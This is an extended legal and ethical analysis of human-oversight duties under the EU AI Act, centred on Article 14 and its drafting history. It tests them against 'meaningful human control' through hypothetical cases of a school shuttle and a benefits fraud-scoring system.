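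This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In a 2021 passage that Griesel and Matschak cite, the Commission declared that AI should never be the sole decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum. The exception is compatible with that declaration because one human may still decide, but it removes the second check in areas where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

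Two checkers will catch some mistakes that one would miss, but they do not guarantee tracing. One officer may know that the camera performs badly at night but assume that her colleague is making the real decision, while he feels responsible for the decision but knows nothing about the camera. This is the same problem as with the programmers and the commanders, although here both people are in the same room and both checks are logged.

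### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. National officials then worked through a series of compromise texts, and the French presidency redrafted the part containing Article 14 in 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and Parliament confirmed its own on 14 June 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives both dates. After negotiations between the three institutions, Parliament approved the agreed text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final regulation, which Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI ACT & UK AI Principles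 Navigator* reproduces, is dated 13 June 2024.

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prints the Commission's wording beside Parliament's amendments. Comparing these with the Council's text and the final article shows where each change came from.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding in 4(a) | "Fully understand" the capacities and limitations | "Understand" them | "Be aware of and sufficiently understand" the relevant ones | "Properly understand" the relevant ones |
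| Detecting anomalies | Included | Left out | Included | Included |
| Qualifier in paragraph 4 | "As appropriate to the circumstances" | "As appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | Same as the Council | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
| Stopping the system | Stop button or similar procedure | Same | Halt in a safe state, with an exception | Halt in a safe state, no exception |
| Biometric check | Two people | Two people separately, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum | Two people with competence, training and authority | All of these elements |

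The apparent weakening from "fully" to "properly" matters little for the tracing condition, because the Delft account never required complete understanding. Nobody fully understands a complex learning system, which is how Griesel and Matschak explain Parliament's softer wording. The negotiators chose "properly", which neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed. The word resembles the "proper moral and technical understanding" in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' restatement of tracing, presumably by coincidence, but Article 14 does not mention moral understanding.

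The word "relevant", which came from Parliament, may matter more. The provider will usually decide which limitations are relevant, and it writes the instructions before knowing every place where customers will use the system. If Article 14 applied to the school shuttle, low winter sun would be a minor limitation on a closed industrial site but a serious one outside a primary school. A provider who had only the industrial site in mind might, in good faith, leave it out of the training.

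The Council was the first to add "and proportionate" to the qualifier in paragraph 4. Six months after the Council adopted its introductory words to that paragraph, Parliament repeated them exactly. Griesel and Matschak call proportionality the core of Parliament's proposal, and Parliament did try to write it into paragraph 1. In the provisional agreement, the qualifier in paragraph 4 still ended with "to the circumstances". The final text omits those words, so the qualifier no longer states what the measures should be proportionate to, although the risks, autonomy and context listed in paragraph 3 are an obvious answer.

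This qualifier applies to all five abilities, including understanding. It is sensible in some cases, since a stop button adds little to a program that calculates scores once a night. But it also lets a provider argue that thorough training is disproportionate to the price of the product or the size of the customer. Griesel and Matschak have a good answer to this argument. They point out that every system under Article 14 is already high-risk, so the demands on oversight should generally be high. A provider who wanted to save on training would have to explain why its high-risk system was different.

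Under the Commission's proposal, the oversight measures had to enable people to do the five things listed in paragraph 4. From the Council's version onwards, the provider has to supply the system in a way that enables people to do them. This makes it clearer who has the duty, but it also makes the duty easier to meet. A provider that supplies a clear manual, a good course and a readable screen has a strong case that it has enabled the overseers, even if they don't complete the course.

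The final Act omits Parliament's exception to the stop requirement, which would have applied where human interference increased the risks or harmed the system's performance. Griesel and Matschak find the removal hard to understand, because switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal. The words "in a safe state" partly address this objection, and a provider might use the proportionality qualifier to reach much the same result as the exception. Parliament's version was closer to the Delft account on this point, since Parliament accepted that a machine can sometimes be better controlled if people cannot interrupt it.

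Other amendments would have strengthened the position of human overseers. In paragraph 1, Parliament wanted overseers to have sufficient AI literacy and "the necessary support and authority", and wanted systems to allow a thorough investigation after an incident. Requirements for competence, training, authority and support became deployer duties in Article 26, and Article 14 does not mention investigation. Parliament also wanted providers to ensure that overseers were specifically made aware of automation bias. The final text requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it, which is weaker because no one has to tell them about it.

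Parliament's paragraph 1 also lacked the word "can" and would have required providers to design systems so "that they be effectively overseen". This may have been a slip, but read literally, it is about whether oversight takes place, while the final text is about whether oversight is possible.

### Parliament's general principle and the missing phrase

Parliament's amendment closest in spirit to meaningful human control was outside Article 14, in a proposed new Article 4a that set out general principles for all AI systems. The first, "human agency and oversight", was defined as developing and using AI as a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy, and works "in a way that can be appropriately controlled and overseen by humans". This wording restored control alongside oversight, four years after the High-Level Expert Group had settled on oversight alone. Unlike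 the group's principle, it would have been part of a binding law.

Article 4a would have been only weakly binding. A recital in an earlier opinion of the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (European Parliament, 2022) provided that AI systems "should respect" the general principles. By June 2023, both the corresponding recital and Article 4a required only "best efforts". Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have complied with the principles, including human agency, just by meeting Articles 8 to 15 and the related duties.

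The principle's main effect on Article 14 would have come through technical standards. Parliament's text would have required standards bodies to treat the general principles as "outcome-based objectives" when writing harmonised standards, the European technical standards that help companies show they comply with the law. An engineer drafting the standard for Article 14 would have had to consider whether people could actually control the system, as well as whether it had a readable screen and a stop button.

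Parliament's Article 4a lists six of the 2019 guidelines' seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental wellbeing. It omits accountability, which would have been the natural place for a rule that somebody must know they are answerable. Parliament may have thought the Act's duties and penalties already dealt with accountability, though they mostly deal with organisations.

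The final Act has no equivalent of Article 4a. Its content remains in recital 27, which lists the seven principles of the 2019 guidelines and describes them as non-binding. The recital repeats Parliament's definition of human agency and oversight almost word for word but attributes it to the guidelines. It restores accountability to the list but explains only the other six principles. It also encourages companies and standards bodies to take the principles into account, whereas Article 4a would have obliged standards bodies to do so.

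The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in any of the four versions of Article 14, or in Article 4a and its recital. A member may have proposed it in one of the many committee amendments that Parliament never adopted, but the institutions did not negotiate over the phrase in this article, so they did not remove it. One possible reason for its absence is that the Act excludes systems for military purposes, and most policymakers would have met the phrase in discussions of weapons.

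Documents trace Article 14 back to the expert group. Besides the seven principles, Parliament's version of recital 13 stated that the rules for high-risk systems should be consistent with the 2019 guidelines. The guidelines were only weakly linked to Delft, and there is no sign here of a direct citation like the one connecting the 2020 vehicle report with the 2018 paper. Any resemblance between Article 14 and the two conditions therefore has to be judged on the wording alone.

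### The five questions

The reasons that count under paragraph 2 are health, safety and fundamental rights. These are public reasons, similar to those in the 2020 vehicle report, and they do not include the deployer's wish to save time. But the paragraph applies them to the overseer's work and does not require the system itself to behave differently when somebody's health or rights are at stake. The shuttle that slowed down at set times could satisfy paragraph 2 if a person was in a position to watch for children and stop it.

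A defender of the article could reply that tracking is a condition on the human-machine system as a whole. If an overseer sees that an output would violate someone's rights and reverses it, the system as a whole has responded to the right reason even though the software did not. The power to override can therefore serve tracking, but only if the overseer notices the problem. Paragraph 4 enables her to understand the system and interpret its output, but it does not guarantee her the facts about a particular case that the software ignored, or the time to look for them.

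Recital 73 uses the language of responsiveness. In the version that Griesel and Matschak discuss, then numbered recital 48, oversight measures should ensure, where appropriate, that the system has built-in limits it cannot override and "is responsive to the human operator". This means that the system should do what the operator tells it. In Veluwenkamp's terms, it serves the operator's motivating reasons, which may or may not be good ones, so a careless operator's system would be just as responsive as a conscientious operator's.

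Article 14 does not require providers to demonstrate responsiveness. Their technical documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, so it must include evidence that people can oversee the system. That evidence could consist of screenshots, training material and a test of the stop function, without any comparison of how the system behaves when a morally relevant fact is present and when it is absent. Article 15 also requires consistent performance in accuracy and robustness, but the shuttle with the timed slowdown was consistent without being responsive.

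Paragraph 4(a) comes close to the first demand of tracing, which concerns understanding. The 2018 definition requires only that a person be "in a position to understand" the system, and Article 14 similarly calls for people who are "enabled" to understand it. The article is stricter about who that person must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted anyone involved in the design or use of the system, while 4(a) concerns the overseers themselves. In the shuttle example, the engineer's knowledge about the cameras would not have been enough under 4(a), and the provider would have had to make it available to the supervisor.

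The match is incomplete because the 2018 definition also covers the possible effects of using the system, while paragraph 4(a) refers to its capacities and limitations. Someone can know that a face-matching system has an error rate of one in a thousand without realising that, in a station with 50,000 passengers a day, it will produce about 50 false alarms daily, and that the police may stop each person flagged. Given the aim in paragraph 2, understanding the "relevant" limitations arguably includes understanding these effects. This is probably the better reading, but the text also allows the narrower one.

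Nothing in Article 14 corresponds to the second demand of tracing. The only awareness it mentions, in paragraph 4(b), is awareness of automation bias. An overseer can know that people tend to trust machines too much without knowing that others may justly blame her for the result. The word "assigned" helps a little, since a person with an official task has some reason to expect questions about it. Parliament's clause on investigations after an incident would have helped more. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers to set out the responsibilities of their managers and staff, but this requirement concerns the providers' quality management, not the overseer's awareness.

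Recommendation 19 of the 2020 vehicle report includes power, knowledge and moral awareness. Article 14 combines the first two, because the same overseers should be able to understand the system, override it and stop it. It does not require moral awareness of anyone, so an overseer could prevent a harm and would know enough to foresee it, but might reasonably think that preventing it was somebody else's job.

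The powers in (d) and (e) go beyond both conditions. They can still make up for software that does not respond to the relevant reasons, but an overseer uses them well only if she has the relevant facts and regards herself as responsible for the outcome.

### A fraud score for benefit claims

Suppose a city's benefits office buys a system that gives each housing benefit claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. The Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to withdraw or reclaim those benefits, so this example treats the score as high-risk. Claims that score above 80 go to a caseworker. If she confirms the flag, the office opens an investigation and suspends payment until it ends, usually after about six weeks. The provider trained the system on past investigations, in which people who had often changed address were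 more likely to have committed fraud.

The provider and the office take paragraph 4 seriously. Under (a), the caseworker attends a one-day course and passes a test on it. She learns that about one in four flagged claims turns out to be fraudulent, that the score is less reliable for people with irregular incomes, and that the system counts changes of address regardless of why people moved. A dashboard alerts her if the number of flags suddenly jumps, which might indicate a problem with the data. This seems to be all that (a) could require.

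For (b), the course covers automation bias, and every morning she sees a reminder on the screen that most flagged claimants have done nothing wrong. For (c), the screen lists the factors that raised each score the most, such as "three addresses in twelve months", and she knows how to read them. For (d), she can clear any flag with one click, and nobody penalises her for doing so. For (e), she can pause the scoring, which halts the system in a safe state because the office then chooses claims for checking by hand and payments continue.

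One morning the caseworker sees two claims with a score of 86, both because the claimant had three addresses in a year. One claimant has been moving to get away from a violent partner. The other has been moving between flats that he secretly sublets. The caseworker knows that the system cannot distinguish the two cases, but she can't either, because the files list addresses without reasons and the office does not let her contact claimants before an investigation. With sixty flagged claims to get through that day, she has seven minutes for each, and she confirms both flags.

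The human-machine system as a whole fails the tracking condition here. The woman's reason for moving ought to matter, but the outcome would have been the same whatever it was. Clearing both flags would not have helped, because then the man's reason would have made no difference. The caseworker has the understanding in (a) and the power in (d), and lacks only the information she needs to use them for the right claimant.

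A regulator could object that seven minutes per claim is not effective oversight. That is common sense, but paragraph 1 requires a design that people *can* oversee effectively, and the provider could point out that its system allows this if the office hires more staff and lets them telephone claimants. The best argument against the provider is that, under paragraph 3, it could have identified these calls as a measure for the office to carry out, as a careful provider probably would have. But a provider that had already built in explanations, warnings and an override could plausibly claim that these were enough, because paragraph 3 accepts built-in measures alone.

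Tracing fails as well. The office has told its caseworkers that they only sort claims and that the investigators decide. Letters about suspended payments carry no name, complaints go to another department, and caseworkers never hear how six weeks without rent money affected anyone. The investigators assume that a human has already considered each case properly. The director knows that he will have to answer to the city council if the system treats people unjustly, but all he has learned about it is that one flag in four is correct.

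The caseworker therefore understands the system but does not regard its effects as hers, while the director accepts responsibility for it without understanding it. She would meet the letter of the 2018 definition if she were in a position to work out that others may blame her, but she doesn't seem to be, since her employer has told her they won't and keeps her away from anyone who might.

The office could correct both failures without changing the software. Before suspending payments, it could ask claimants why they moved and show their answers to the caseworker. It could also tell her that the suspension is her decision, put her name on the letter and let her know how each case ended. Article 14 does not oblige the provider to ensure any of this.

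## Duties around Article 14: deployers, records, explanation and liability

The benefits office told its caseworker that the decision was not hers, then suspended two people's payments without finding out why either had moved. Article 14 could not correct this, because it binds the provider and most of the trouble lay in how the office organised the work. Other articles of the AI Act bind the office and come closer to the tracing condition than Article 14 does, mainly because one of them requires competent overseers. But none of them requires anyone to know that they are answerable, and European liability law does not fill that gap.

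| Provision | Who owes it | Who receives it | What they receive | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Their staff | Measures that support learning about AI | Must someone understand the system? |
| Article 9, risk management | Provider | Authorities, on request | Evidence that the provider has looked for risks and reduced them | Whose reasons count? Must responsiveness be shown? |
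| Article 12, logs | Provider | Deployer and authorities | A system that records events automatically | Must someone know they are answerable? (slightly, for biometric identification) |
| Article 13, instructions | Provider | Deployer | Information on limits, risks and oversight measures | Must someone understand the system? |
| Article 26(2), overseers | Deployer | The overseers | Training, authority and support | Must someone understand the system? |
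| Article 27, rights assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Market surveillance authority | An account of who may suffer harm, and how | Whose reasons count? Must someone understand the system? |
| Article 86, explanation | Deployer | The person whom a decision affects | An explanation of the decision and the AI system's part in it | Must someone know they are answerable? (indirectly) |

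Most of these duties are not yet in effect. According to Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules in Chapter III, which include Articles 9, 12, 13, 26 and 27, will not apply to most systems until 2 December 2027. Articles 4 and 86 are in other chapters, so it is less certain that the delay covers the right to an explanation in Article 86.

### Competent overseers

Under Article 26(2), reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must "assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. This is stricter than both Article 14 and the 2018 definition, neither of which requires anyone to understand the system. Because it also requires the same person to have authority, it covers knowledge and power, two of the three elements in Recommendation 19 of the vehicle report.

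The word "support" would help the caseworker most. She has seven minutes for each claim and may not telephone claimants. If oversight exists to prevent risks to fundamental rights, she arguably needs enough time and information to recognise such a risk. The office could reply that paragraph 3 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, and that the provider never mentioned telephone calls. The better reading is probably that the office may choose among hiring staff, reducing the number of flags and allowing calls, but may not refuse all three. No court has had to decide this, because the duty does not apply yet.

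Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authority and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An office that learned it was cutting off people who had fled violence might therefore have to stop using the score. It would then be responding to the right reason, but late, and only because somebody had noticed. In this office complaints go to another department, so the people who understand the score never hear about its mistakes.

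Some deployers may do much less than the article requires. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who holds the post, but not whether that person is competent or has time to do the work.

An overseer who knows she lacks support has some protection if she speaks up. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the AI Act, so the caseworker could report the seven-minute limit as a breach of Article 26(2). This addresses the vehicle experts' worry about an engineer who stays silent because she fears for her job. It does not help if the caseworker believes the decision belongs to the investigators, since she then has little reason to report anything.

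### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4 covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old wording beside the new. Providers and deployers used to have to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among the people who operate and use AI for them. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, meaning that companies must try to improve literacy but need not succeed.

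This weakens tracing, which requires at least one person who understands the system. A company could probably meet the new Article 4 with a good course that few people finish. The loss is small for overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) still requires them to be competent. It matters more for people like the director of the benefits office, who expects to answer to the city council for the score. Nobody has assigned him to oversee it, so Article 26(2) does not cover him. Article 4 covers him only if he counts as dealing with the system's operation and use, and even then he need not reach any particular level of AI literacy.

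The Act's definition of AI literacy is more demanding than the duty. It includes awareness of the harm AI can cause and takes account of people's respective rights and obligations. It therefore covers effects in the world, which Article 14 does not clearly do. A director literate in the Act's sense would know that a wrong flag can leave someone without rent money for six weeks, and might well realise that this was his responsibility.

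### Logs and instructions

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control, and deployers must keep them for at least six months. If a claimant's appeal takes eight months, the deployer may already have deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

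The Act links these records to a human only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. An officer who knows the log names her beside each match has some reason to expect questions about it. But the log shows only that she confirmed the match, not whether she regards the decision as hers. The fraud score does not identify anyone biometrically, so its log need not name the caseworker.

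Article 13 does more to help deployers understand the system. The provider must give them complete, correct and comprehensible instructions that cover the system's limitations, the circumstances that may reduce its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. The instructions must also cover any known or foreseeable circumstance of use that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes the system's effects as well as its technical limits. If it was foreseeable that people fleeing violence would move often, the provider of the fraud score would have to state that the system counts changes of address and warn that the score may put these people's benefits at risk.

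The provider owes this information to the deployer, which is usually an organisation, so the warning could stop at the office's purchasing department. Only the duty to assign competent overseers makes it likely that the caseworker reads it. Even after reading it, she cannot tell which claimants have fled.

### Risk management as a possible source of tracking

Article 14 does not require the system itself to respond to moral reasons, but Article 9 comes closer because it affects how the provider designs the system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The provider addresses the remaining risks through controls, information and training. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

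Suppose the provider of the fraud score realises that the score will flag people who are escaping violence. The provider could add a field for the reason for each move, and train the system to ignore moves that a refuge or the police have confirmed. The woman's reason for moving would then change the result, as the tracking condition requires. The reasons for such a change are public, since the office's wish to save money does not count under Article 9.

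But the provider has to think of the risk first, and the article's rules on testing may not help. Tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand, and must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Suppose the system flags 1,000 claims and 250 of them are fraudulent, which meets a threshold of 25 per cent. Among the 750 innocent claimants are 20 people who moved to escape violence. If the provider corrected the system so that it no longer flagged them, 250 of 980 flags would be right, or about 25.5 per cent. A complete failure to respond to this reason therefore changes the metric by only half a percentage point, which the provider would be unlikely to investigate.

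A test for tracking would score the same claim twice, once with evidence of violence and once without, and compare the results. Article 9 permits such a test but does not require it in general, though a careful provider might need one to establish that it had reduced a known risk. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not require anyone outside the company to make that judgement.

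Article 9 therefore requires part of what tracking requires, because providers must look for morally relevant facts and change the design when they find one. It is weaker than the scenario testing in EU vehicle law, where an approval authority runs its own tests.

### Rights assessments and explanations

Before the benefits office first uses a high-risk system, it must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27, which EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, places this duty on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

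This is a good opportunity for the office to discover the problem with changes of address, because it knows its claimants better than the provider does. Article 27 requires less of the office once it has found a problem. The office has to describe its oversight but does not have to show that it will work. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but the article does not provide for sending them to claimants. Unlike Recommendation 19 of the vehicle report, Article 27 does not rule out deployment when nobody suitable can answer for the system.

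The assessment could also have ensured that the person responsible for the score understood its effects. The director already expects to answer for it, and he would learn what it does to people if he had to write the assessment himself. But the article does not specify who must write it. His office may rely on an earlier assessment, even one by the provider, and the Commission's AI Office must supply a questionnaire, including through an automated tool, to simplify the task. The director could therefore sign a completed form and learn little from it.

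*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may examine fundamental rights more rigorously before they deploy a system. The paper treats providers' duties as fully harmonised, which leaves states little room to add to them. On this view, a country that wanted a named and informed official responsible for each public system could more easily require this through the deployer's assessment than through the provider's duties.

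Article 86 is the only provision in the table that gives a right directly to the person harmed. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas of use, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

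If the woman asked, the office would presumably have to tell her that three addresses in a year had raised her score and that a caseworker had confirmed the flag. She could reply that she had been escaping a violent partner, and the office would learn this crucial fact for the first time. But her payments would already have stopped, and Article 86 does not oblige the office to reconsider. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Only the word "meaningful" in Article 86 supports this reading.

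AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on the algorithmic society, expects the right to explanation in Article 86 to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to a similar right in data protection law. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

Having to give explanations could also make people at the office feel answerable. Article 86 creates a small version of the forum for explanations that the vehicle experts wanted. A caseworker who had to write to the woman would find it hard to keep seeing the job as only sorting claims. However, the duty falls on the office, so a complaints department can send a standard letter, and the caseworker may never hear that anyone asked for an explanation.

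### Compensation without blame

The European Union planned two liability laws for AI but kept only one. The Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a company's breach of duty, such as failing to design for effective human oversight, had caused the system's harmful output. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. National law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

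The surviving law is the new Product Liability Directive. It requires the victim to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. The directive treats software as a product and the AI Act's providers as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if the company refuses.

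The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date from 9 December, which many summaries still give. Member states have until 9 December to change their national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken only first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports.

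Suppose the school shuttle, sold after that date, hits a child in low winter sun. The family shows that people were entitled to expect the cameras to detect the child, and that the failure to do so caused the injury. The manufacturer has to pay, whether or not the engineer or the supervisor did anything wrong. Without such a law, the family might have had to find a careless individual, even though each of the many people involved had done their job properly.

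That strength is also why the directive leaves a gap in blame. Compensation helps the family equally whether it comes from the manufacturer, an insurer or a public fund, so the law can choose whoever is best able to pay. But blaming someone is fair only if they knew enough, or should have, and could have acted differently. With knowledge and responsibility split between the engineer and the supervisor, nobody clearly meets those conditions, even after the family has been compensated.

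*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem, and some accidents are nobody's fault, but the shuttle accident was avoidable. If one person had both known of the danger and felt responsible for it, the shuttle might have stayed off that street. Looking for a culprit may seem vindictive if the family has its compensation and the manufacturer has a financial reason to improve the cameras. However, compensation helps put such a person in place only indirectly, if the expected cost persuades managers to do so.

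Disclosure may also provide some answers. Germany's act lets courts order evidence from third parties, such as suppliers, as well as from the defendant. Such an order could reveal a file recording the engineer's concern about low sun, and somebody might then have to explain why the concern went no further. But a court will order only what is necessary and proportionate for the claim, and a company that settles early may never have to disclose its files.

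Part of the liability gap also remains. Manufacturers can usually avoid paying if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited to reveal the defect. This defence could matter for the unpredictable learning machines that worried Matthias. Reed Smith notes that member states may depart from it, and that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it.

The two benefit claimants would probably get nothing from the directive. It compensates for personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, but not for a suspended payment. It is also aimed at manufacturers and other suppliers of products, and the office is only a user. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leave national liability for fault unaffected, so the woman could sue the office under national law. She might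 have to show what the office did wrong, and the withdrawn directive could have made such a claim easier.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who does not deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may, by accident or by design, bear the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. This protects the technology and harms the operator. The ethics group's 2018 statement also uses the crumple zone image.

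One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. Operators took much of the blame, although a light on the control panel had misled them. It showed that a valve had received the command to close, but the valve was still open. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. In both cases the operators made real mistakes, but focusing on those mistakes can draw attention away from the people who designed the situation.

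Article 26(2) protects reasonably well against the crudest form of this blame-shifting. Suppose the benefits office gives the caseworker's job to a temporary worker with no training, who confirms every flag. When newspapers discover the wrongful suspensions, the office announces that a human checked each case and made an error. Because the worker was not competent, the office has breached its own duty under Article 26(2). An authority can act against the office, and the worker can cite the breach in her defence.

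The actual caseworker is in a more difficult position. She attended the course, passed the test and had authority to clear any flag with one click. The office could argue that it gave her everything the law requires and she confirmed the flag anyway. The certificates that prove the office's compliance also make it easier to blame her. Her best defence is that seven minutes and a list of addresses were not the "necessary support", which is the vaguest requirement in the paragraph.

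Authority also differs from power in the sense of Recommendation 19. The vehicle experts required that a person have a fair chance to avoid wrongdoing before she is blamed for it. The caseworker is allowed to clear any flag, but she doesn't have that chance because she lacks the relevant facts.

Just telling her she is answerable could therefore make things worse. It would satisfy the fourth of the five questions, on awareness, but she would still be unable to tell the two claimants apart. Telling her would be fair only if the office also gave her the missing facts and time to consider them.

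Article 26(2) regulates what deployers do before harm occurs and does not limit whom they may blame afterwards. Even if an authority penalised the office for giving too little support, the office could try to dismiss the caseworker, and whether it succeeded would depend on national employment law. Legislation can limit who is blamed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. A similar rule for overseers could bar employers from disciplining them for errors they had no fair chance to detect.

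## Putting Article 14 into practice

Providers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The 2026 Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and benefit decisions, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Garrigues confirms both new dates. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

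The lack of standards matters for human oversight because Article 14 calls for overseers who can "properly understand" a system and remain aware of automation bias, but does not specify how to establish either. Whoever decides how to do so will largely determine how much of the tracing condition applies in practice, and will have to account for evidence that people are often poor at this kind of oversight.

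### Commission guidelines on classification

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help companies and authorities decide whether a system is high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes the draft as non-binding but the most informative guide so far to how authorities will apply the rules. The draft's section on general principles limits the guidelines to classification and promises separate ones on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. The draft therefore does not explain how to organise or measure oversight.

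The draft closes one loophole. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it cannot change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. The benefits office could not argue that its fraud score is harmless advice because a caseworker confirms every flag. Under the draft, oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status, not a way to escape it. This leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged but removes a reason to appoint a human just for show.

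The Commission has also drafted a template for the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must complete under Article 27. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, and that feedback is open until 15 January 2027. Deployers could also volunteer to try it out, and they will have to use it once it is final. The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), which requires deployers to describe their oversight but not to show that it works.

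### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard is more useful to a company than guidelines, because a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first reference published under the AI Act is for EN 18286. This standard covers the provider's quality management under Article 17, so a company that follows it is not thereby presumed to comply with the human oversight requirements.

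The standard for Article 14 is still a draft, prEN 18229-3. The public could comment on it until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body. The European committee must address the comments and approve a final text before the Commission can publish a reference to the standard. Companies that follow older advice may also consult the wrong document. In February 2026, VDE expected EN 18229-1 to turn Article 14 into engineering and governance measures, as described in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026). By May, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed that part as "Logging" and human oversight as a separate part.

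DIN's published contents list for the new part sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention when an alert occurs, and continuous monitoring. This division is more practical than the three modes in the 2019 guidelines, since each category can fail in a different way. A reviewer may find a mistake only after the harm is done. Someone who waits for alerts will miss a fault that the system does not register, which was the weakness of Germany's technical supervisor. Someone who monitors continuously may stop paying attention.

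Several headings in the draft cover matters that Article 14 does not mention, including the time available to react, and overload and conflict. A provider that had to consider these would find it harder to ignore a caseworker with sixty claims a day or a shuttle supervisor whose video arrives several seconds late. The draft also has a clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Under the Delft account, such cases are acceptable if the system meets both conditions.

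Most importantly, the draft has a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness of it. A serious test would go beyond the statute, which requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of the bias. But "testing" could mean a quiz on the definition of automation bias, or giving overseers wrong outputs and counting how many they catch. The two clauses take up less than a page, while the requirements for remote biometric identification, which include mechanisms to keep the two reviewers independent of each other, take up more than two pages.

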